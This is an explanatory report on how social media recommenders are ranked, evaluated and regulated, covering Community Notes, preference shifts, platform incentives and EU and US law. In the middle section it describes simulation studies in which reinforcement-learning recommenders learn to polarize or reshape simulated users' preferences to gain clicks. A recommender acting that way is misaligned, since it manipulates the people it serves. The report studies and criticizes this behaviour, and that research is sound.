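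The software also excludes some people's ratings. The 2022 version made a provisional decision on each note, then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those decisions less than 66% of the time or who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of the raters. They exclude careless people and vandals, but can also exclude someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

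Wojcik and colleagues compared the method with Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be favorable. In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users, Republicans rated the new method's notes about 10 points more helpful than the baseline methods' notes, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful. People who saw the new method's notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the earlier rule. The company used this survey to select the algorithm, and results used for selection tend to overstate how well the chosen algorithm performs. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was about 26%. This later figure is a better estimate of the notes' effect, though the April survey did not test the earlier rule again.

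### Correct notes that never appear

Notes substantially reduce reposts once X displays them. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. It found that a displayed note cut later reposts by 61% on average, though by less for political posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, which used a different method and covered about three months of 2023, estimated a reduction of 46%.

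But notes usually come late. In the first of these studies, half of the reposts in the first 36 hours after posting came within about six hours, while the median note appeared after 18 hours. As a result, notes prevented only about 15% of all reposts of the posts they corrected. Chuai and colleagues estimate that displaying every note two hours after the post would have prevented 52%. The bridging rule causes some of the delay, because X has to wait for ratings from both sides.

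Most notes never appear at all. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analyzed 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The rate varies greatly by topic:

| Topic of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
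| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found the same pattern in national elections. Around the 2024 American election, X published 6.9% of notes about the election, compared with 14.7% of all notes. The gap was smaller in Britain, France and Germany but in the same direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the design causes this, because a rule that requires agreement will leave the most divisive posts uncorrected.

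A low rate doesn't prove that the rule hides correct notes, because many notes are wrong or badly written, so individual cases are more persuasive. During the Los Angeles mayoral race in 2026, a false rumor spread on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Raters on the two sides disagreed even though anyone could check the vote count.

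IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports a broader check by NewsGuard, which found no visible note on 176 of 189 posts that repeated false claims about the midterm elections. The check doesn't explain why the notes were missing. For some of the posts, perhaps nobody had written a note, or too few people had rated it. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 85% of notes were still waiting for enough ratings from people with different views, and raters had agreed to reject only 3%.

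Missing ratings can hide helpful notes even when every rater is honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the software missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40% in every condition tested. Sabotage was also easy. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, none of those notes appeared, because the filter could no longer distinguish the saboteurs from other raters. Apart from the saboteurs, the simulated raters behaved as the software assumes, so these figures show how the method can fail, not how often it does on X.

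Placing viewpoints on a single line also misses a second way in which people disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second line improved predictions of ratings that were not used to fit the model, while a third barely helped. The main line resembles left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

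It isn't clear what X should do about this. A rule that required agreement across both lines of disagreement would publish even fewer notes, while one that accepted agreement across either would publish some notes that one side strongly rejects. The software finds these lines in the ratings, and a small minority of volunteers casts most of those, so the heaviest raters may be determining which disagreements a note has to bridge.

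Low publication rates may also reduce the supply of notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs. Writers who focus on elections will see their notes published less often than those who report scams. X has allowed AI accounts to write notes since late 2025, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, but human volunteers still rate them. AI accounts could speed up the writing without resolving disagreements among raters.

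A defender of the rule can say that X has no independent way to tell whether a one-sided note is true. Wojcik and his co-authors put the heavier penalty on helpfulness because they considered it worse to display a bad note than to miss a good one. That choice is reasonable if other fact-checkers cover what the notes miss, but it is harder to defend when notes replace them. Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States in 2025 and now uses a similar system. Its Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its decisions, said the notes were not an adequate replacement, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

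Agreement across a divide is therefore a better guide to what people will accept than to what is true. Acceptance may be enough for ordering a feed, since a post that fails to win agreement from both sides only moves down the page. But a feed that ranked everything this way would also push down accurate reports that one side dislikes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's Diverse Approval ranker, which tried a version of this method, had no clear effect on polarization.

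### Giving creators and others a vote

Rankings also affect people other than those who rate or watch the items. A song's place in a list matters to the musician, and a shop's ranking affects its sellers. A common way to account for these interests is to add a term for them to the ranking score. Amanda Aird, Robin Burke and their colleagues developed an alternative called SCRUF-D, which treats the final ranking as an election.

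*Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) describes a system in which each fairness concern, such as exposure for local musicians, has its own software agent. The agent measures how fair recent recommendations have been on that concern, estimates how suitable it is to promote the concern to a particular user, and ranks items by how well they serve the concern. When a user asks for recommendations, the system assigns one or more agents to that user and combines their rankings with the one from an ordinary recommender.

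Suppose the recommender ranks four songs for a listener in the order A, B, C, D, and the agent for local musicians ranks them C, D, B, A. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, C gets 4 points, A and B get 3 each, and D gets 2, so the listener hears C first. If the agent's points count for half, A wins with 3 points, and B and C get 2.5 each.

The main advantage over a fixed bonus is that the agents can respond to what has already happened. If local musicians have had plenty of exposure this week, their agent can promote them less. It can also concentrate on listeners who are open to unfamiliar music. The Borda count has the same drawback here as it did for the three friends. The points don't reflect whether the listener would enjoy C almost as much as A or would turn C off at once.

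SCRUF-D can use other voting rules, including ones based on head-to-head comparisons. According to *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026), fairness and accuracy conflicted in the tests, and each voting rule resolved the conflict differently. The designers still have to choose among those results and decide which concerns get an agent. A person who never uses the platform but is harmed by what others read there has no vote unless the designers create an agent to represent them.

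### Asking a panel to set the goals

A deliberative panel is one way to avoid leaving those decisions entirely to the company. The organizers choose perhaps a few hundred people at random, including some who don't use the platform. The members read evidence, question experts, discuss the options in small groups and then vote. They could decide, for example, how much viewing time a platform should give up to reduce hostility between political parties. Engineers would then look for weights that meet the goal.

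The members' answers should be closer to their reflective preferences than quick survey answers after a video, because the members have had time to learn the downsides of each option. Random sampling also gives light users and outsiders a say that they don't get from activity data.

But a panel that has spent a weekend on a question may reach a conclusion that most users would reject. The organizers can also influence the result through the evidence and options they present. A panel that can choose only between two of the company's proposals has little power over the company's objectives.

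The members will still disagree at the end, so the panel needs a voting rule too. Voting is easiest when the options lie along a single scale, such as how strongly to demote insults. If everyone prefers settings closer to their own ideal, majority votes can't go in circles, and the middle member's ideal beats every alternative. When the panel must choose a second setting at the same time, such as how much local news to add, votes can go in circles again. Whoever sets the order of the votes may then be able to decide the outcome.

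## Does a recommender change the preferences it measures?

Weighted sums, surveys and voting rules take people's preferences as given, but a feed can change them. Suppose a man has no particular interest in true crime. His feed shows him murder documentaries most evenings, and after three months he enjoys them, clicks on them and says in a survey that he wants more. The ranking now matches his preferences very well. It would match them equally well if the system had detected in the first week that he loved gardening and had shown him that instead. His clicks, survey answers and return visits could look the same in both cases.

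A close match between ranking and preferences is therefore weaker evidence of good service when the ranking helped produce the preferences. The man isn't necessarily worse off, since people often acquire tastes they are glad of, but the match can't show whether he has.

### The loop from exposure to data

Lerman describes the process as a loop. What people do becomes data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see influences what they do next. As this repeats, both the user and the system's estimate of the user can change. These changes are hard to tell apart because either one can alter both the feed and the clicks.

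A wrong estimate can last a long time. If the system predicts that a woman dislikes cooking videos, it seldom shows her any, so she has few chances to prove it wrong. Chance differences in early popularity can also grow. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman summarizes, people chose among songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Each song's popularity varied widely between groups with identical settings, and the song's quality, measured without the ranking, predicted it poorly. The downloads reflected the order of the list as well as the listeners' taste.

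A small change in exposure can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign to reduce late-night use of a large Chinese short-video platform. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers that it was time for bed. For about a week, it raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The change increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.2%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

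Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed tastes that people already had. In their view, the system had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment, and it corrected this because of the response to the clips. After the campaign, the feeds shifted mostly toward categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity content. Games' share of recommendations rose 3.9% and anime's rose 2.5%, while books' share fell 2.4%. Users also played a larger share of their recommendations in almost every category.

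But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had discovered demand for it. Habit could explain part of the lasting effect, since the digital addiction experiment found that a temporary change in use carries over into later weeks. People may also watch different things at 2 a.m., which would change their feeds without revealing a hidden taste. The platform assigned the campaign at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the campaign caused the changes, but it can't cleanly separate what the system learned about users from how the users themselves changed.

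### When changing the user pays off

Ranking formulas like X's rate a post by the reactions it is likely to get now. Some companies also use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the sequence of recommendations with the highest total reward, such as the most clicks over a month. A post can then be worth showing for its effect on the user's later behavior, even if the user ignores the post.

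Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits tampering if, in some situation, it would recommend something different if it had been trained in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Right-wing articles make her more partisan, which raises her chance of clicking left-wing ones, up to 75%. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

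Suppose the system has 30 recommendations to make, and eight right-wing articles are enough to bring her to the limit. Showing only left-wing articles would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing the eight right-wing articles first would earn

8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

With only ten recommendations, the same plan would produce 2.3 clicks instead of 4, so it increases clicks only if the system optimizes over a long enough series of recommendations.

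The trained system followed a plan of this kind. It spent about a quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, and the next quarter mostly showing articles from the other side. It then switched to articles the user agreed with. It used the same plan on left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, but didn't try to polarize the centrist, on whom this didn't work. A much cruder rule, which picked sources at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept leading to the manipulative plan anyway. But the comparison suggests that the plan had little commercial advantage, even in a simulation where tampering worked.

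Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated another incentive, which is that predictable people are easier to satisfy. Their users choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences, and they drift toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers valued the items that users chose in three ways:

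| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences a random feed would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximized long-term engagement moved users into one small region of possible preferences. It scored best in the first column, the only one that ordinary engagement data can approximate. The items it recommended were worth about nothing by the preferences users started with. The recommender that maximized immediate engagement also shifted users' preferences, though less, so a system can have this effect without planning ahead.

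Because a real platform can't observe preferences directly, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The model overestimated the long-term recommender's total across the three measures, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. It still scored that recommender well below the one trained on all three measures.

Both studies are simulations with no real users. The researchers wrote the rules by which recommendations changed people, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive. The results show what such systems can learn to do, but not how often they do it on real platforms.

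### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best field evidence on whether feeds change people comes from the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people in the main sample had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately study the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

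| Change in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions the other way.

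Newly followed accounts may explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in their chronological feeds after they turned the algorithm off. After the experiment, these feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

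This complicates using a chronological feed as a baseline, because users may have found many of the accounts they follow through the algorithm. If so, audits like the one of Twitter compare an algorithm's current choices with a feed its earlier choices helped shape.

A new follow could also mean that the algorithm showed someone an account they would always have liked. A changed opinion about the war in Ukraine is harder to explain that way, although a political opinion isn't a preference about posts. The data on followed accounts cover only the 2,387 people whose accounts the researchers could examine, and the analysis of feeds covers even fewer.

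The comparison between switching on and switching off is also weaker because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who had picked the chronological one may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality. The change in views also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and its direction depends on what X promoted in 2023.

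### A loop through other people's likes

People's reading can also become more extreme without any change in their tastes. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a platform that ranks news by

popularity = clicks + η × highlights,

where a highlight is a like or a share and η is its weight relative to a click. Readers prefer to click on articles from their own side and on articles near the top of the list. They highlight only articles close to their own views, and people with extreme views do so more often.

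Suppose a careful article about a vaccine gets 60 clicks and 3 highlights, while an alarming one gets 40 clicks and 16 highlights. If each highlight counts as one click (η = 1), the careful article leads by 63 to 56. If each counts as two (η = 2), the alarming one leads by 72 to 66. Its higher position then brings it more clicks, which help keep it there. In the model, a larger η increases engagement but makes what people read more polarized and, on average, less accurate. Personalizing the ranking increases polarization further, with little effect on accuracy.

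Germano and colleagues looked for this effect after Facebook raised the weight of comments, reactions and shares in 2018. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, became more hostile to the other side and more likely to hold extreme positions than people who did not. But people choose where they get their news, so the two groups may have diverged for other reasons.

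The 2020 randomized trials on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect on attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that those trials were too short and changed too few people's feeds to affect what everyone else posted and shared. Their explanation is plausible, but it means an ordinary A/B test can't settle the question. Testing it would require changing the ranking for whole communities at once and following them for longer.

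### Users who train their feeds

Users can influence the loop too. A listener may skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want twenty more like it. Someone may like a post they care little about to steer what the algorithm recommends.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They analyzed data from 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. The songs played in random order regardless of what people did, so any difference between the groups had to come from what the researchers had told them about the algorithm. People told that it gave more weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that it gave more weight to listening time.

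The researchers also told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This group liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the other half, made three more skips within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more information. In a survey afterward, nearly half of all participants described trying to influence algorithms elsewhere. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

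Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues answer that people who expected recommendations also used the pause and rewind controls more, which did not appear in the instructions. But if participants were being carefully strategic, those with recommendations at stake should have responded more strongly to the information about which signals counted, and they did not clearly do so.

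*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view and expects most users to pick what they like best, with little strategic behavior. Five minutes with an unfamiliar player probably does encourage more strategy than an hour of scrolling on a sofa, and the survey answers don't show how often people try to train their feeds. Many users may do so occasionally without it affecting most of their clicks.

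Even occasional strategic clicking makes users' behavior harder to interpret. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of someone who enjoys horror and a few comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the platform gives her a feed that is half comedy. If she avoids the comedies, she gets a feed that suits her better and the platform gets more clicks, but the platform's data now suggest that she doesn't like comedy at all. A new algorithm that could pick out the few comedies she likes would start from misleading evidence.

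Strategic behavior can also bring users' actions closer to their reflective preferences. If a man is tempted by gossip but avoids clicking on it because he wants to see less of it, his behavior reflects a preference that impulsive clicks would hide. However, someone with no interest in gossip wouldn't click either, and the system has no simple way to distinguish the two.

### Whose preferences should count?

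If a person's preferences change, someone has to decide which of them a recommender should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth +100. Three in a row total +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him. Bob would object to this beforehand but approve of it afterward.

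They compare eight standards for such cases and find a weakness in each:

| Which preferences should count | Objection |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Any manipulation is acceptable if it wins approval in the end |
| Those the person started with | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
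| Those the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still push them in unwanted directions |
| Those at each moment, but the system must leave the course of preferences unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at the next step only | Clickbait can still win, and the system loses the benefits of planning |
| One set chosen as correct, such as what the person would endorse on reflection | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still lead the person away from it |
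| All those the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the result worse than having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that optimizes for a user's starting preferences has no incentive to change them, but it can still harm the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

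Several of these standards resemble what platforms already do or could do. Maximizing engagement over months is close to counting preferences at each moment. Asking people the next morning whether they were glad they watched gives more authority to later preferences, so it could reward a feed that had made them glad by changing their preferences. A daily time limit gives authority to the preferences a person had when setting it. Reflective preference avoids favoring preferences merely because they came first or last, but people need information to reflect, and much of it may have come from the feed.

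Comparing a person's outcome with what would have happened without a recommender is also not simple, because a social media app has to show posts in some order. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed as the baseline in their 2022 simulation, but a random feed influences people too. The X experiment suggests that a chronological feed can still reflect the effects of an earlier algorithm.

The numbers alone aren't enough to judge whether a change is acceptable. If Bob had disliked jazz instead of conspiracy theories and grown to love it after one evening, the numbers could be the same, yet few people would object. The important differences may be whether he knew what the system was doing, whether his new beliefs are true and whether he could easily go back. None of the eight standards covers these directly.

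A platform could measure how much a new ranking changes users' tastes by keeping a random group on the old ranking for a year, then asking them and everyone else to rate the same fixed set of posts. Differences in the average ratings would show how the new ranking had shifted tastes. Each group's engagement and satisfaction with its own feed can't show this. The platform could also ask people at the start which changes they would welcome. Someone might welcome a taste for jazz or long articles about history, but not want the feed to change his politics.

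## Why do platforms keep ranking by engagement, and what could change that?

Platforms have good evidence that ranking by predicted engagement gets people to use their apps more, and most platforms earn money from that use. They have little commercial reason to spend a year finding out how their feeds change people's tastes.

### The platforms' case

Companies have mostly compared engagement ranking with chronological feeds, and people use chronological feeds less. In the 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and co-authors switched randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In an internal Facebook experiment in 2018, time spent had fallen only 3% after ten days, but it was still declining, and the test feed kept some of Facebook's usual rules.

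Neither result included retention. In platforms' own experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1 to 9% more daily users in the long run than chronological ones, though outsiders can't check most of those tests.

People may leave a chronological feed both because it is less compulsive and because it is worse. In the 2020 trials, the chronological feed raised the share of political posts on Facebook by 15%. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) adds that such feeds can show people more abuse and untrustworthy material.

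Netflix can't offer a chronological feed of friends' posts, so researchers there made a different comparison. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used the viewing records of two million Americans to model which of about 7,000 titles, if any, a person watches on a given day. In the model, a title's appeal depends on what the person has watched before, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The researchers then replaced Netflix's recommendations with simpler ones:

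| Recommendations | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, Netflix's method ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

No real viewers received these recommendations. But Netflix ran an experiment that randomly varied how often it recommended different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

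The study shows that Netflix benefits from knowing people's tastes. It doesn't test a system that uses the same knowledge to optimize for something else, such as satisfaction. It also measures engagement rather than welfare. Its model counts a day with enough viewing the same way whether the person found a film she loved or was too tired to turn off the television. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users.

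The chronological trials are good evidence for ranking posts in some way, but they too fail to show that predicted engagement is the best thing to rank by.

### What a small gain is worth

On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Meta said that its largest update yet to Reels ranking had raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, according to Kundu in *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*. That is 0.15%, or three extra sessions for every 2,000, although Kundu describes the increase as sharp.

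Even so, the update may be worth a lot of money. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. If half of that came from Instagram and revenue rose in proportion to sessions, the update would bring in about $150 million a year. Both assumptions are crude, but the estimate shows why a company would pay a large team to find such gains.

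By the same reasoning, Meta has a financial motive to use its survey question about returning, because using it raised sessions, even if only by 0.030%.

### Targets, rivals and the cost of asking

*Better Feeds* presents proposals by 16 experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, several of whom wrote studies described earlier. It attributes part of the problem to how companies judge their staff. Many technology companies give each team a goal and a few numerical "key results" for a quarter or a year, and some tie pay to those results. A team with a September deadline can show by then that clicks have risen, but not that users will still be glad of the change next summer. A company may therefore end up with a feed built for clicks even if its executives care more about retention.

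Engagement data are much cheaper to collect than survey answers. Ranking by engagement also has a political advantage, because a company that ranks by quality has to define quality, and half the country may disagree with its definition. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for letting staff judge which topics were trending, the company shut down many projects that relied on human judgment.

Competition discourages platforms from acting alone, because people who spend less time on one app can spend it on another. The terms of an August 2026 legal settlement suggest how much this matters to Meta. The company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to end claims by nearly every US state that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. According to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*, Meta guaranteed about $12.7 billion, and the other $5.3 billion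 depends partly on whether other major platforms adopt similar protections.

Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the same restrictions, perhaps because teenagers who reach their daily limit on Instagram would then have fewer other platforms to turn to. Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit* suggests that the settlement gives Meta a reason to lobby them, but the payment alone gives it the opposite incentive, since Meta pays more if they agree.

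### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

Some bad recommendations hurt the company as well as the user. Others are profitable, and better measurement won't remove them.

| Problem | Example | Does the company gain by fixing it? | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor measurement | Clickbait that raises clicks now and drives people away later | Yes | Surveys and longer tests |
| Badly chosen team targets | Notifications sent to meet a quarterly goal | Yes, but the team may not | Different targets, checked over a longer period |
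| Conflict with the user | Videos that keep someone up past midnight | Often not | Limits that users set, regulation or liability |
| Harm to other people | An insult that its readers enjoy | Often not | Goals that don't depend on readers' preferences |
| Social trap | An app that students use because their friends do | No | Limits that apply to everyone at once |

Long experiments can help show whether a ranking hurts the company as well as its users, or whether their interests conflict. On YouTube, for example, demoting "trashy" videos eventually raised watch time, so the old ranking was a mistake even by the company's own standards. But if a change leaves people more satisfied after a year and they still use the app less, the company has a financial reason to undo it.

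Measuring users' welfare perfectly would not remove that reason to rank by engagement. It could even make things worse, because a company that can tell users' impulses from what they value can also target those impulses more precisely.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms of service. Article 38 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data.

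Neither duty has changed the main feeds much. When Moehring and colleagues reviewed the disclosures in 2025, most listed the signals a platform used but not their weights. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weights, and both said engagement signals counted most. No platform disclosed how it evaluated its recommenders or the teams that built them. The feeds without profiling were either chronological or the same for everyone. They were often hard to find, and few people used them.

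The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' health. The European Commission has used this duty to challenge the feeds themselves:

- In February 2026 it found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and other features could lead to compulsive use. It wanted TikTok to disable some of them, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.
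- In July it reached similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. Duffy (2026), in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, reports its criticism that users can easily dismiss Meta's reminders to take a break.
- In November it challenged TikTok's engagement-based ranking directly. Officials said this was the first enforcement action of its kind that they knew of, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

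All three findings are preliminary, and the companies dispute them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. It may first have to settle what "addictive design" means, since the term still has no precise definition (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*).

The November case concerns videos that are legal and follow TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". The Commission argues that watching hundreds of them in a row can harm people who are sad or worried about their bodies. It analyzed about 20,000 videos and found that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that viewing time continued to outweigh users' requests to see less. The Commission suggests that TikTok give more weight to explicit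 preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

Giving more weight to "not interested" would help people who know what they want to avoid, but it would do less for someone with an eating disorder who asks for more diet videos. The harm the Commission describes comes from repetition, so limiting similar videos in one session would address it more directly than changing the ranking signals. TikTok already tries to spread such videos out, but the Commission found its methods ineffective.

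A further law, the KIDS Act, would cover children. The Commission proposed it on September 17, 2026, and it went to the European Parliament and the Council for examination, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. By Martin's account, it would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Several large platforms already include survey predictions in their formulas, so they might comply without changing much. A stricter rule would have to set a minimum weight for the other signals. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, expects the act to overlap with a planned Digital Fairness Act, which should also cover many of these design practices.

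### Lawsuits and feed laws elsewhere

The Meta settlement leaves personalized ranking in place, but teenagers in the participating states will be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and parents who use Meta's supervision tools can make it the default. The other terms mostly restrict use. People under 18 get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more, and most of both apps is off by default between midnight and 6 a.m.

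The night-time block might work better than a limit one teenager sets for herself, because she misses less by going to bed if her friends are offline too. However, the block covers only Meta's apps and leaves messaging on.

Meta's settlement with states in a social media addiction case covers 48 states and still needed court approval when the parties announced it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Florida refused to join, and New Mexico had already won its own case. A judge there ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps, and the company said it would appeal, according to ABC Audio's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (2026).

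Some states have also passed laws about feeds. California and New York limit the personal data that platforms can use to recommend content to minors. Minnesota's 2024 law requires platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and users' explicit preferences against engagement, and to report experiments on more than 1,000 users. By March 2025, courts had blocked many of the broader state laws on online safety while lawsuits continued.

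On September 8, 2026, Australia's government announced a draft Digital Duty of Care Bill, due to go through consultation, that would also give users a choice. Platforms would have to send new and existing users over 16 a notification offering either personalized recommendations or a feed from the people they follow, according to NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). Fines could reach A$109.2 million. Most experts would have preferred a rule that kept algorithmic recommendations off until users chose them, according to The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*.

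A notification that people have to answer should reach far more of them than a setting in a menu. But its wording and what happens if someone closes it without choosing will also matter. The choice is also narrow, because a user who likes discovering new musicians and dislikes political insults would have to keep both or give up both.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

*Better Feeds* argues that laws against personalization target the wrong thing, since a personalized feed can serve people's considered wishes as well as their impulses. Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein makes a similar distinction in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*. He welcomes recommendations that suit his tastes but objects to those that exploit people's biases or lack of information.

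The proposals for the United States have three parts:

- **Disclosure.** Platforms would publish the data and weights their recommenders use, their measures of long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge the teams responsible.
- **Choice.** Users would get several recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and controls that the platform must honor. Minors would get the long-term version by default, or an unpersonalized feed if the platform doesn't know enough about what is good for them.
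- **Long experiments.** Every year, platforms would freeze the design for a random group of users for at least 12 months, publish how that group compares with everyone else, and let an outside auditor check the work.

For countries with fewer constitutional limits, the group proposes making long-term value the default for adults too, and requiring platforms to measure and publish harms to people at particular risk.

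### Free speech

US courts treat some ranking decisions as speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms disclose their policies on subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". Later that year, a district court let California's restrictions on feeds for minors take effect. It distinguished moderation decisions that express a point of view from functions such as maximizing the time users spend on a platform.

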